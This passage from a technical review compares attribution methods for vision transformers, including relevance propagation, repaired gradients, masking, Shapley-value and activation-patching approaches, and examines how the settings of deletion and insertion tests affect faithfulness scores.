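and the 2 in the denominator removes the doubling. Achtibat and colleagues justify the even split with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. A product is zero as soon as either factor is zero, so neither factor achieves anything alone and both deserve the same share.

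The softmax rule follows from a first-order expansion. Let z_i be the inputs and s_j the outputs. The derivatives are ∂s_j/∂z_i = s_j(δ_ij − s_i), where δ_ij is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. Each output is then a linear part plus a remainder b_j:

$$s_j = \sum_i s_j(\delta_{ij} - s_i)\,z_i + b_j$$

Output j has relevance R_j, which is R_j/s_j per unit of output. Multiplying input i's term by this cancels s_j and leaves z_i(δ_ij − s_i)R_j. Adding up over all outputs gives the relevance of input i:

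$$R_i^{\text{in}} = z_i\Big(R_i - s_i\sum_j R_j\Big)$$

The bracket compares the relevance of attention weight i with the relevance it would have if relevance were proportional to the weights. If all tokens had equally useful values, the bracket would be zero for each of them, because moving attention from one to another would change nothing.

Suppose the softmax inputs are 1.10 and 0, which give attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and suppose the first weight has relevance 0.8 and the second has none. The first input then receives 1.10 × (0.8 − 0.75 × 0.8) = 0.22, and the second receives 0. The other 0.58 goes to the remainder. Achtibat and colleagues count this share as preserved because LRP treats a constant as an extra input, but no patch receives it.

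These rules still give noisy maps on vision transformers, so AttnLRP also uses the γ-rule in the linear layers outside attention, which enlarges the dominant contributions before dividing the relevance. In the small example, y₂ received −2 from x₁ and 4 from x₂. With γ = 1, the rule doubles the positive contribution, so y₂'s relevance of 2 splits into −0.67 and 2.67 instead of −2 and 4.

Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP with ViT-B on 3,200 ImageNet images. They removed pixels from most to least relevant, then from least to most relevant, and measured the area between the two resulting logit curves. AttnLRP scored 6.19 and Transformer-MM scored 2.60. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from 2,000 partly masked versions of each image, scored 4.71.

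Most of the gain came from the γ-rule, as a comparison with CP-LRP shows. CP-LRP, a method from *XAI for Transformers* (2022), treats the attention weights as constants and sends all relevance through the values. Adding the γ-rule raised its score by 3.53, from 2.53 to 6.06, while AttnLRP's treatment of softmax and products added only another 0.13. Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax in vision transformers when speed matters, and they warn that γ has to be tuned to the model and dataset. According to *HiLRP* (2026), Swin needs further rules because AttnLRP and Transformer Attribution conserve relevance only where all tokens attend to each other.

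### Repairing the gradient itself

LRP replaces the ordinary backward pass with its own rules. In *LibraGrad*, Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) instead looked for the fault in the gradients. Most convolutional networks are linear plus a constant in a small neighbourhood of any image, so multiplying every input and every bias by its gradient and adding the products gives exactly the class score.

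Transformers lose this property because products count double, for the reason given above, and divisions make contributions vanish. Layer normalisation, for instance, subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so it turns both (3, 1) and (6, 2) into (1, −1). Since scaling the input does not change the outputs, the products of inputs and gradients add up to zero for each output, although the outputs are not zero.

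LibraGrad changes only the backward pass, so the prediction stays the same. It treats the attention weights, the standard deviations in layer normalisation and the gates inside activation functions as constants. The remaining computation is linear, so the contributions add up to the class score. Mehri and colleagues measured the gap between the class score and the sum of all contributions in seven large models. For FullGrad, the method described earlier that adds up input and bias contributions, LibraGrad reduced the average gap from 11.0 to 0.0.

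The repair also improved their deletion scores, where higher is better and a random map averages 25.4. FullGrad+, which adds up such maps from every layer, rose from 40.6 to 64.2, compared with 44.9 for AttnLRP. On DeiT III, a later version of DeiT, FullGrad+ rose from 41.9 to 71.5. Layer normalisation was the main cause of the problem. On the model EVA2-S, the method scored 71.7 with the full repair, 49.9 without the part for layer normalisation, and 48.0 with no repair.

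With the repair, one Grad-CAM variant's score fell from 60.3 to 46.7 on DeiT III in a comparison with object outlines, so Mehri and colleagues slightly overstate the improvement when they call it universal.

Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, have a different complaint about gradients, namely that they are unstable. They write each layer as a matrix that depends on the image and then acts on it, F(X) = L(X)X + B. By the product rule, its derivative has two parts:

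$$D_X F = L(X) + \big(D_X L(X)\big)X$$

L(X) is what the layer does to this image, while the other part measures how the layer's behaviour would change if the image changed slightly. This second part can be the larger one even when the behaviour hardly changes. For example, if f(x) = g(x)·x with g(x) = 1 + 0.01 sin(1000x), then g always lies between 0.99 and 1.01, but near x = 1 the term g′(x)x swings between about −10 and 10. DAVE drops this part in every layer, which amounts to holding constant the same quantities as LibraGrad.

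Wróbel and colleagues found that the resulting maps still showed a grid pattern from the patches. DAVE therefore repeats the calculation for 50 copies of the image, each with a little noise and a rotation of up to 20 degrees either way. It rotates the results back, averages them and multiplies the average by the pixel values. Evidence on the bird lines up once the results are rotated back, while the grid pattern lands in different places and tends to average out.

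On DeiT-B, DAVE scored 63.5% in a test of whether the map's strongest point falls on the marked object, compared with 55.5% for Transformer Attribution and 54.6% for AttnLRP. In a test of how much of the map lies inside the object's bounding box, DAVE scored 78.6% on ViT-B, below Transformer Attribution's 80.8%. The evidence for its faithfulness is thinner because Wróbel and colleagues removed pixels only from least to most important. The class probability stayed highest when they used DAVE's ranking, which shows that DAVE can find pixels that don't matter, but not that it ranks the important ones correctly.

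### Dividing relevance at the residual connection

Rollout gives the residual path a fixed half. Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, make this share depend on the image. Their method, GradSkip, starts from the size of the last layer's activations multiplied by their gradients. It then moves relevance backwards with

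$$R_{l-1} = \beta_l\,W_l^\top R_l + (1-\beta_l)\,R_l$$

where W_l is an attention matrix whose rows add up to 1. It gives more weight to heads with strong gradients and to heads whose attention is concentrated on few tokens. The share β_l compares the gradient-weighted size of the layer's output O_l with that of its input O_{l−1}:

$$\beta_l = \frac{\sum|\nabla O_l \cdot O_l|}{\sum|\nabla O_l \cdot O_l| + \sum|\nabla O_l \cdot O_{l-1}|}$$

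Buratti and colleagues intend relevance to pass almost entirely along the residual path when a layer leaves its tokens unchanged. Taken literally, though, the formula sets β_l to one half in that case, just as in rollout. Because of the absolute values, strong evidence against a class can also score as highly as strong evidence for it.

The test results are nevertheless good. The table covers 5,000 ImageNet images and gives the insertion score minus the deletion score, with removed pixels replaced by the mean colour. The last column gives the computation for one map on ViT-B, in billions of arithmetic operations. MUTEX, the strongest competitor, tests many masked versions of the image.

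| Method | ViT-B (higher is better) | DeiT-B (higher is better) | Operations per map, in billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradSkip | 0.45 | 0.47 | 69.39 |
| MUTEX | 0.43 | 0.44 | 1,002.55 |
| AttnLRP | 0.29 | 0.31 | 67.16 |

GradSkip thus slightly outperforms MUTEX with about a fourteenth of the computation. On DeiT-B, the strongest point in its heatmap fell on the object in 83.1% of images, compared with 83.7% for MUTEX and 47.2% for AttnLRP. GradSkip's lead over MUTEX depends on two settings that Buratti and colleagues tuned on ImageNet's validation set, which also supplied the test images. Without the threshold that discards heads with weak gradients, GradSkip's score on ViT-B drops from 0.45 to 0.37, below MUTEX's.

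AttnLRP performs poorly here, which is hard to reconcile with its large lead in its own paper. The tests differ, and that lead depended mostly on the γ-rule, whose settings may also differ.

### Does adding up correctly make a map faithful?

Conservation gives relevance the same unit as the logit, so a patch with a score of 2 accounts for 2 points of the logit. A wrong total can also reveal an error in the rules or the code. But conservation constrains only the sum of a DeiT heatmap's 196 scores, so a map that assigned the whole logit to one patch of sky would satisfy it. Rollout also conserves its total, although its map ignores the class.

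Sensible rules for dividing the total don't guarantee a unique attribution either. You et al. consider the product x₁x₂x₃, which equals 24 when the inputs are 2, 3 and 4. If a network first multiplies x₁ by x₂, AttnLRP's even split gives the three inputs 6, 6 and 12. If it first multiplies x₂ by x₃, they receive 12, 6 and 6. Both divisions add up to 24, and both networks compute the same function. Setting any one input to zero lowers the result by 24, so the function's behaviour doesn't justify ranking one input above another.

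You and colleagues found the same effect in a small attention network without softmax, trained on handwritten digits. They computed the same function in two orders, and the two sets of AttnLRP scores correlated at only 0.79 with each other. The two sets' correlations with leave-one-out effects were 0.07 and −0.07. Standard transformers have a softmax between the two products, so this reordering isn't possible there. On a normal language model classifying film reviews, AttnLRP's correlation with leave-one-out effects was 0.22 and CP-LRP's was 0.52. However, AttnLRP did slightly better when words were removed in order of relevance.

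Mehri and colleagues found that conservation and deletion scores are only loosely related. Integrated Gradients averages gradients between a blank image and the real one. Across their seven models, its sums differed from the class score by an average of 6.2, compared with 216.1 for their implementation of CP-LRP. Yet CP-LRP had the better deletion score, 39.8 against 32.1. Leaving all bias terms out of the repaired FullGrad+ breaks exact conservation, but it lowered the deletion score on EVA2-S only from 71.7 to 71.5.

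It isn't clear that the patches should account for the whole class score. DeiT adds a position vector to every token, and Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier LRP methods violate conservation because they ignore this vector. Some of the relevance may belong to a patch's position rather than its content, and a heatmap that gives each patch a single colour can't separate the two.

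The two bird classifiers show a limit that better rules can't remove. Any method that has to divide the same total equally between head and wing will give both classifiers the same heatmap, no matter how differently they respond when the head is hidden.

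## How is a patch's importance measured by removing or transplanting it?

Hiding a bird's head in an image and running the classifier again is the most direct way to measure how the output changes without the head. Methods that do this don't need gradients or rules for passing relevance through a softmax, but they require many runs of the model and a choice of what a hidden patch should look like.

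### Occlusion and RISE

Occlusion slides a grey square across the image and records the class score at each position. A region's importance is the drop in the score when the square covers it. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used occlusion to find out whether a network was identifying the object itself or relying on its surroundings.

Hiding the bird's head with a square the size of one patch lowers the both-parts classifier's score far more than the either-part classifier's. But the result depends on the size of the square. A larger square that covers the head and wing together lowers both scores by 0.8, which shows that the either-part classifier uses evidence the small square missed.

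*RISE* hides many regions at once. It draws a 7×7 grid, keeps each cell with probability ½, enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the image, shifts it by a random amount and multiplies the image by it. Hidden regions fade to black. After N such masks, the score of pixel p is

$$S(p) = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\,N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I\odot M_i)\,M_i(p)$$

where f is the class probability, I the image, M_i(p) the value of mask i at that pixel and E[M] the average mask value, here ½. Each score thus estimates the average class probability over the runs in which the pixel was visible. The masks are coarse because hiding pixels independently could change the prediction through tiny, meaningless alterations, and would also require more samples.

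The paper tested two convolutional networks, using 4,000 runs per image for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. On ResNet-50, RISE had a deletion score of 0.108, against 0.142 for occlusion with a 64×64-pixel square, and an insertion score of 0.727 against 0.662. Occlusion needed far fewer runs, since the square has only 441 positions on a 224×224 image when it moves in steps of 8 pixels. Even with thousands of runs, some RISE maps remained noisy.

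RISE scores also have no natural zero. Suppose the masks hide each of the four patches independently with probability ½. For the either-part classifier, the head scores (0.8 + 0.9)/2 = 0.85. The sky makes no difference, so it gets the average over all four cases, (0.1 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.9)/4 = 0.65. For the both-parts classifier, the head scores 0.55 and the sky 0.35. The irrelevant sky therefore scores higher in the first model than the head does in the second. Only differences within one map are informative, and the head scores 0.2 higher than the sky in both maps.

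### Leaving tokens out

Self-attention works with any number of tokens, so a transformer can process an image with patches missing. Englebert, Stassin and colleagues use this property in ViT and DeiT in *Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling* (2023). Their method, TIS, adds the position vectors to the tokens and then drops half of the tokens before the first layer. The remaining 98 keep their position information. Dropping tokens also avoids covering patches with black squares, which might count as evidence for some class.

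TIS doesn't choose the tokens at random. It first runs the complete image and treats each component of the tokens in each layer as a small map with one value per patch. In a base model with 12 layers and 768 components, that makes 9,216 maps. A clustering algorithm condenses them into 1,024 typical ones, and for each of these TIS keeps the 98 patches with the highest values and runs the model on them. Patch j then gets the score

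$$\text{TIS}_j = \frac{\sum_m w_m M_{mj}}{\sum_m M_{mj}}$$

where w_m is the class probability with mask m, and M_mj is 1 if that mask keeps patch j and 0 otherwise. Like RISE, this averages the class probability over the runs that included the patch.

Englebert and colleagues compared the methods on 5,000 ImageNet images. On DeiT-B, when they replaced removed pixels with the mean colour, TIS scored 0.42 (insertion score minus deletion score) and RISE scored 0.30 with about four times as many masks. TIS also led with black and random replacements, but with blurred replacements Integrated Gradients came first with 0.30, ahead of TIS with 0.25. Englebert and colleagues report good results with as few as 128 masks but note that TIS doesn't apply directly to hierarchical models such as Swin.

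An example from Englebert and colleagues shows how much the choice of class score matters. The dataset labels a photograph "kite", meaning the bird of prey, but the model predicts "bald eagle" with a probability of 0.998 and gives "kite" 0.0004. The TIS map for "bald eagle" highlights the bird, while the map for "kite" highlights the background. This is probably because leaving out the bird weakens the evidence for an eagle, and the softmax then shifts part of the eagle's probability to other classes, including "kite". When they removed the softmax, they could make the "kite" map highlight the bird too, but the maps became less specific to one class.

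### Shapley values for the two bird classifiers

Occlusion removes a patch from the complete image. The reverse procedure adds the patch to an empty image and measures how much the score rises. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) places both in a framework of 26 methods and points out that they take little compute, since they need only about one run per patch. Shapley values also cover all the cases in between, where some of the other patches are visible.

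Let v(S) be the class score when only the patches in the set S are visible, and let d be the number of patches. The Shapley value of patch i is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{S \not\ni i}\binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big)$$

The sum runs over all sets of patches that don't contain i. Equivalently, one can reveal the patches one at a time, record how much the score changes when patch i appears, and average this change over all possible orders. The values of all patches add up to the score of the complete image minus the score of the empty image. Patches with equivalent contributions get equal values, and patches that never change the score get zero.

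In the four-patch image, the sky and branch get zero. The head comes before the wing in half of the orders. For the either-part classifier, the head adds 0.7 if it comes before the wing and 0.1 if it comes after, which averages 0.4. For the both-parts classifier, it adds 0.1 if it comes before and 0.7 if it comes after, which also averages 0.4. By symmetry, the wing gets 0.4 for both classifiers.

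| Measure of the head's importance | Either-part classifier | Both-parts classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it from the complete image | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Add it to the empty image | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Shapley value | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Removal measures how much the classifier's output changes when only the head is missing, and insertion measures how much it changes when only the head is present. The Shapley value averages the two results, so both classifiers get the same heatmap. Better sampling or more runs wouldn't make the heatmaps differ, because these values are exact.

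The missing information is the interaction between the two parts. It equals the score with both parts visible, minus the two scores with only one visible, plus the score with neither. This gives 0.9 − 0.8 − 0.8 + 0.1 = −0.6 for the either-part classifier and 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.1 = +0.6 for the both-parts classifier. A negative value means the parts can replace each other, and a positive value means they work together. But each value describes a pair of patches, and a single heatmap can't display values for all 19,110 pairs of DeiT's 196 patches.

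One can also report two numbers for a set of patches. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, define a set's sufficiency as the class score when only that set is visible, and its necessity as one minus the class score when only that set is hidden. For the head alone, sufficiency is 0.8 and necessity is 0.2 with the either-part classifier, and these values are reversed with the both-parts classifier.

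According to Gu and colleagues, methods that search for good sets of regions currently score best on insertion and deletion tests, although they optimise almost the same quantity that those tests measure. A greedy search tries every remaining region at each step and keeps the one that helps most. For 196 patches this takes 19,306 runs of the model, and it can still miss patches that help only in combination. Gu and colleagues therefore also search over sets of a fixed size. They score random sets, keep the best ones and sample the patches in them more often.

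### Training a network to predict Shapley values

Computing exact Shapley values for 196 patches would require about 10⁵⁹ runs, one for every possible set of patches. Estimating them from random sets is feasible but slow. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) found that KernelSHAP needed more than 100,000 runs per image before its estimates settled. The paper's method, ViT-Shapley, trains a second vision transformer, the explainer, to output the values for all patches and classes in a single run.

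The training has two stages. Covert and colleagues first fine-tune a copy of the classifier, called the surrogate, on images with random patches missing, so that its predictions stay close to those the original makes for complete images. To hide a patch, they block all attention to its token, which has the same effect as leaving the token out. Without fine-tuning, predictions stayed close to those for complete images while less than a quarter of the patches were missing, but diverged as more were removed. This is a concern for TIS, which drops half of the tokens from a model without this fine-tuning.

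In the second stage, the explainer sees the complete image and learns to predict what the surrogate does with random sets of patches. For each set S, its error is

$$\Big(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big)^2$$

and its outputs always have to add up to the score of the complete image minus that of the empty one. Covert and colleagues prove that the explainer approaches the true Shapley values as its average error approaches the lowest possible level, so they never have to compute any true values for training. The lowest possible level is usually above zero. For the two bird classifiers, the best prediction for the head alone is a rise of 0.4, when the true rise is 0.7 in one and 0.1 in the other.

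The table gives results for 1,000 images from ten ImageNet classes and for X-rays with abnormalities. "Leave-one-out" means occluding one patch at a time.

| Method | ImageNet classes, insertion (higher is better) | ImageNet classes, deletion (lower is better) | X-rays, insertion | X-rays, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Shapley | 0.985 | 0.691 | 0.971 | 0.307 |
| RISE | 0.977 | 0.860 | 0.957 | 0.573 |
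| Transformer Attribution | 0.967 | 0.779 | 0.900 | 0.551 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.969 | 0.917 | 0.926 | 0.694 |
| Random order | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.849 | 0.847 |

Leave-one-out barely beats a random order in the deletion test on the ImageNet classes. Large objects fill these pictures, so other patches can usually make up for a single missing one, much as in the either-part classifier. ViT-Shapley scores best in every column of the table, and Covert and colleagues estimate that KernelSHAP would need about 120,000 runs per image to match ViT-Shapley's accuracy. These tests use the surrogate, which favours a method trained to explain it, but ViT-Shapley also scored best when the tests used a separately trained model.

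A more serious problem is that the values describe the surrogate, which can follow a different rule from the original classifier. An ideally trained surrogate outputs the average prediction that the original would make on full images containing the visible patches. Suppose that almost every training photograph with a bird's head also shows a wing. When only the head is visible, the surrogate of the both-parts classifier should output nearly 0.9, because a wing is probably behind the mask, whereas the original outputs 0.2. On partial images, this surrogate would therefore behave like the either-part classifier.

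### Transplanting activations

Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, object to both removing and inserting pixels. Removing a patch underestimates its importance when other patches contain the same evidence, as in the either-part classifier. Inserting a patch into a blank image misses what it contributes in combination with other patches, as in the both-parts classifier. The researchers propose transplanting the patch's token instead of its pixels.

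Activation patching comes from research on the inner workings of language models. It involves running the model on one input and saving its activations, then running it on a second input while overwriting some activations with the saved ones. In Izadi and colleagues' method, CAAP, the first input is the photograph and the second is a white image. For each patch, CAAP copies the tokens of the 3×3 block around it from the photograph's run into the white image's run, in the first two thirds of the model's layers (the first 16 of 24 in ViT-L). The model updates the class token from this mixture, and the final class score is the patch's importance. All patches can share one run if each has its own class token, so CAAP needs far less computation than RISE.

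Izadi and colleagues stop at two thirds because patches attend increasingly to other patches of the same object up to the middle layers, and later attend more to the background. Deletion and insertion results were also best at intermediate depths. Copying a single token without its neighbours gave worse results than copying any larger block they tried.

CAAP was tested on 500 ImageNet images. The table gives the insertion score minus the deletion score in percentage points, so higher is better. The LibraGrad row uses LibraGrad's repaired gradients, multiplied by the tokens and summed over layers. In the last two rows, the same 3×3 blocks are applied to pixels.

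| Method | ViT-L | DeiT III-L |
|---|---|---|
| CAAP | 30.75 | 33.28 |
| LibraGrad | 19.22 | 35.77 |
| Grad-CAM | 21.40 | 30.37 |
| Rollout | −11.58 | −5.54 |
| Paste the pixels into a white image | 13.88 | 31.17 |
| Remove the pixels from the photograph | 10.86 | 18.79 |

The values for pasting are the differences between the insertion and deletion scores that Izadi and colleagues report. Their table lists these differences as 10.63 and 22.16, which don't match the scores and make CAAP's advantage look larger.

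CAAP leads by a large margin on ViT-L, but LibraGrad leads on DeiT III-L. The two methods share two authors, so LibraGrad was probably run correctly. The order on DeiT III-L may not be stable, though, because CAAP scored 36.86 on that model in a separate comparison of two versions of CAAP. RISE did better than CAAP on ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult images, scoring 23.13 against 20.33 on ViT-B.

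### Is a transplant more causal than a removal?

Hiding a patch and running the model again to see what changes is a causal experiment, as is CAAP. The difference is that hiding a patch alters the picture, while CAAP alters the token. Izadi and colleagues present CAAP as a measure of a patch's causal effect, and describe changes to the pixels as a poor substitute.

A token can contain information from patches other than its own. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with an invented language model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early component copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Restoring only that neuron's saved value in a run on random words brings back "Prize", because the value already reflects both words.

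The same can happen with the bird. In a both-parts classifier, the wing's tokens may have collected the head's information by layer 16. Transplanting the wing could then produce a score near 0.9, although a picture of the wing alone gets 0.2. A sky token that had collected information about the bird could also score well. CAAP measures whether the information at a position is enough for the class, and that information may have come from elsewhere in the picture. Hiding the head in the photograph before copying the wing's tokens would test this. If the wing's score fell, part of it had come from the head.

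CAAP also copies activations in only one direction, from the intact run into the corrupted one. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that this tests whether the activations are sufficient, while copying in the opposite direction tests whether they are necessary. They use the examples of an OR gate and an AND gate, which correspond to the either-part and both-parts classifiers. Copying into the corrupted run reveals both inputs of the OR gate but neither input of the AND gate, and copying the other way does the opposite. A high CAAP score therefore doesn't show that the model needed the patch.

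CAAP also uses unnatural inputs. With 196 patches, the class token draws on at most nine tokens from the photograph and at least 187 from a white image, a combination that no real picture produces. Izadi and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found that black, white, mean-coloured and noisy blanks gave similar insertion and deletion scores, so at least the colour of the blank seems to matter little.

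The main evidence for CAAP's faithfulness comes from deletion and insertion tests, which change pixels. On ViT-L, CAAP's ranking predicts the effects of these changes better than the other methods do, including the two that measure the effects one block at a time, so it is useful for ranking patches. But if changing pixels were a poor guide to what caused a prediction, these scores couldn't show that CAAP is a better guide than changing pixels.

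## What do deletion and insertion tests measure?

Most of the scores quoted so far come from deletion and insertion tests, so any flaw in these tests affects the comparisons between methods. Both tests use a heatmap to rank pixels or patches, change the image in that order, and rerun the classifier after each change.

In the deletion test of *RISE*, one sets the highest-scored pixels to zero, a fixed number at a time, until the image is completely black. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy and restores the original pixels, again beginning with the highest-scored. If f_k is the class probability after step k of n, and f_0 is the probability at the start, the area under the curve is

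$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{f_{k-1}+f_k}{2}$$

Each term is the area of a trapezoid between two neighbouring points of the curve. The total area under the curve is roughly the average class probability during the test, so a good heatmap should give a low area in the deletion test and a high one in the insertion test.

Deletion and insertion tests use only the order of the scores, not their size. A map that gives the head 0.51 and the sky 0.50 does as well as one that gives them 0.99 and 0.01. Wu and colleagues' definition of faithfulness, however, also requires the differences between scores to be right, and their test, SaCo, is meant to check whether a map meets that definition.

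### The test on the four-patch image

The either-part classifier recognises the bird almost as well from the head or the wing alone as from both. If a heatmap ranks the patches head, wing, sky, branch, deleting them in this order lowers the probability of "bird" from 0.9 to 0.8 and then to 0.1, where it stays. The four trapezoids under this curve have average heights of 0.85, 0.45, 0.1 and 0.1, so the deletion score is 1.5/4 = 0.375. Inserting the patches in the same order raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.8 and then to 0.9, where it stays. The average heights are now 0.45, 0.85, 0.9 and 0.9, so the insertion score is 3.1/4 = 0.775.

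Now suppose the heatmap wrongly puts the sky ahead of the wing. The deletion score rises to 0.55, because the wing keeps the probability at 0.8 for one more step. The insertion score barely moves, from 0.775 to 0.75, since the head has already brought the probability to 0.8 and the wing can add only another 0.1. For the both-parts classifier, the same mistake has the opposite effect:

| Classifier | Ranking | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion |
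|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either-part | Head, wing, sky, branch | 0.375 | 0.775 | 0.4 |
| Either-part | Head, sky, wing, branch | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| Both-parts | Head, wing, sky, branch | 0.225 | 0.625 | 0.4 |
| Both-parts | Head, sky, wing, branch | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.2 |

A heatmap that misplaces a patch can look nearly perfect in one test because the classifier is insensitive to that mistake there. The difference between the deletion and insertion scores shows the misplaced patch equally well in both classifiers.

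The table also shows why comparing deletion scores between models is risky. The best possible ranking scores 0.375 on one classifier and 0.225 on the other. If a method has a lower deletion score on DeiT than on ViT, that may be because DeiT loses confidence more quickly, not because the maps are better.

### Settings that change the score

Some tests remove the least important patches first, so a larger area is better. In the four-patch image, the branch goes first, then the sky, the wing and the head. The probabilities are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and the area is 0.775, the same as the insertion score. The scores match because inserting the k most important pixels produces the same image as removing all the others, as *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) explains.

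The two tests agree only if they use the same replacement for missing pixels and continue until every pixel has been removed or inserted. *RISE* uses black in one test and blur in the other. Gevaert and colleagues remove at most 15% of the pixels (which would be about 29 of DeiT's 196 patches) because the images look less realistic as more pixels are removed. With this limit, removing the least important pixels first checks only the bottom of the ranking.

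Gevaert and colleagues also leave the intact image out of the average and use only the values after each removal. This lowers the correct ranking's deletion score for the either-part classifier from 0.375 to 0.275. The score also depends on how many patches the test removes at each step. If it removes two at a time, the correct ranking scores 0.3 and the one with the misplaced sky scores 0.65. Some papers, such as Mehri and colleagues', report deletion scores for which higher is better instead of lower.

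The choice of class score can also change the result. *RISE* uses the probability, which depends on the logits of rival classes such as "squirrel" as well as the logit of the class being tested. Gevaert and colleagues use only the tested class's logit, so their score misses changes in rival logits. They add a test that counts how many pixels must be removed before the predicted class changes, which takes rival classes into account even when the model outputs logits.

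These choices are all reasonable, but they leave a lot of freedom to pick settings that favor a particular method. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* shows that seemingly innocent changes to the settings can shift the results considerably, and proposes ranking methods across many settings.

### What does the classifier make of a hole?

For a network that expects a complete grid of pixels, removing part of an image means replacing it with something else. *RISE* uses a blurred background for insertion because an oval region inserted on a plain background has sharp edges and might look like a balloon to the classifier. For deletion, it uses a plain fill because a good classifier can often guess the missing details of a small blurred region from its surroundings.

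Black patches can mislead a classifier too. Jain, Salman and colleagues (*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, 2022) removed 16×16-pixel patches from 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They blacked out the patches for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and dropped the corresponding tokens for ViT-S, a small vision transformer. In one example, ResNet-50 classified a partly masked flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. ViT-S either kept its original prediction or changed it to "sea slug".

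The same thing happened across the dataset. With half of each image blacked out at random, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while ViT-S still spread its predictions fairly evenly over all classes. Once a quarter of the image was black, ResNet-50's new predictions were largely unrelated to the original class. Its predictions also changed quickly when Jain and colleagues removed the least conspicuous regions first, so the loss of important evidence can't have been the main cause. They call this effect missingness bias. Mean-coloured and randomly coloured patches produced similar results. Blurring reduced the bias but left many objects recognisable.

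This can make a deletion test useless. Jain and colleagues tried it with LIME, an attribution method that switches random regions on and off, 1,000 times in their experiment, and fits a linear model to the resulting logits. The weight of each region in the linear model is its score. For each network, they compared four rankings:

- LIME scores for the network itself
- LIME scores for a network of the same design, trained from a different random start
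- LIME scores for the other architecture
- random scores

They then removed the highest-ranked patches and counted how many predictions stayed the same. On ResNet-50, predictions changed at about the same rate under all four rankings. On ViT-S, removing patches ranked by the network's own LIME scores changed the most predictions, followed by those ranked by its sister network's scores. The ResNet-50 and random scores had little effect.

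LIME also used blacked-out patches to compute its scores, so the ResNet-50 result may mean that the test couldn't distinguish a good ranking from a bad one, or that LIME never produced a good one. Retraining ResNet-50 on images with half of their patches missing made the four rankings distinguishable, but it could have improved both the test and the LIME scores, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. Under either explanation, a steep deletion curve on the original ResNet-50 is weak evidence that a heatmap is faithful unless a random ranking gives a clearly flatter curve.

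### Dropping tokens in DeiT and Swin

Dropping tokens is easy in DeiT. As in TIS, one can remove the hidden patches' tokens after the model adds the position vectors, then run the rest of the network unchanged. This avoids having to choose a colour to fill the hidden patches.

Part of ViT-S's advantage comes from the transformer itself. When Jain and colleagues blacked out pixels for ViT-S too, it still showed much less bias than ResNet-50. Dropping tokens reduced the bias further. Retraining ViT-S with half of its tokens missing hardly changed how often its predictions stayed the same when parts of the image were removed, so they concluded that vision transformers don't need retraining for such tests.

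That conclusion may be too strong for tests that use probabilities, because Covert, Kim and Lee found that a ViT's predictions drifted when many patches were missing. The two findings are compatible, since a model can keep the same top class while its confidence falls a lot. But the deletion test measures that fall, and even when tokens are dropped, some of it may come from the unusual input.

Dropping tokens also limits the test's resolution. When a region doesn't line up with the patches, Jain and colleagues drop every token the region touches. If a heatmap shows fine detail inside a patch, as AttnLRP's can, that detail doesn't improve its score.

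Missing tokens cause two problems in Swin. First, its attention windows have a fixed size, though one can work around this by blocking attention to the missing tokens. Second, its merging layers combine 2×2 blocks of tokens and need all four vectors. Any missing vector must be replaced, which again requires choosing a baseline, this time inside the network.

One solution is to remove only whole blocks of 32×32 pixels that line up with Swin's final 7×7 grid. Every merge then has either all four vectors or none, and the final average can skip the missing cells. However, the test can rank only 49 regions, and Swin was not trained on inputs with such gaps.

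### Different baselines favour different methods

Tests that replace pixels remain common for transformers too, and their results depend on the baseline that replaces the pixels. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) compared eleven baselines, including black, random colours, noise, the mean colour of the dataset or the image, shuffled pixels, and images with scrambled frequencies. They ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods for a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The ranking of the methods changed considerably with the baseline.

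A linear model is enough to see why. If f(x) = Σ w_i x_i + c, replacing pixel i with the value b lowers the output by

$$w_i\,(x_i-b)$$

Suppose a model's output is f = 3x₁ + x₂, and the pixels are x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.9. Replacing the first pixel with black (0) lowers the output by 1.5, while replacing the second lowers it by 0.9, so the deletion test gives a better score to a map that ranks the first pixel higher. If the replacement is medium grey (0.5) instead, the first pixel doesn't change, and replacing the second lowers the output by 0.4. The test then gives a better score to the opposite ranking, although the model and the image are the same.

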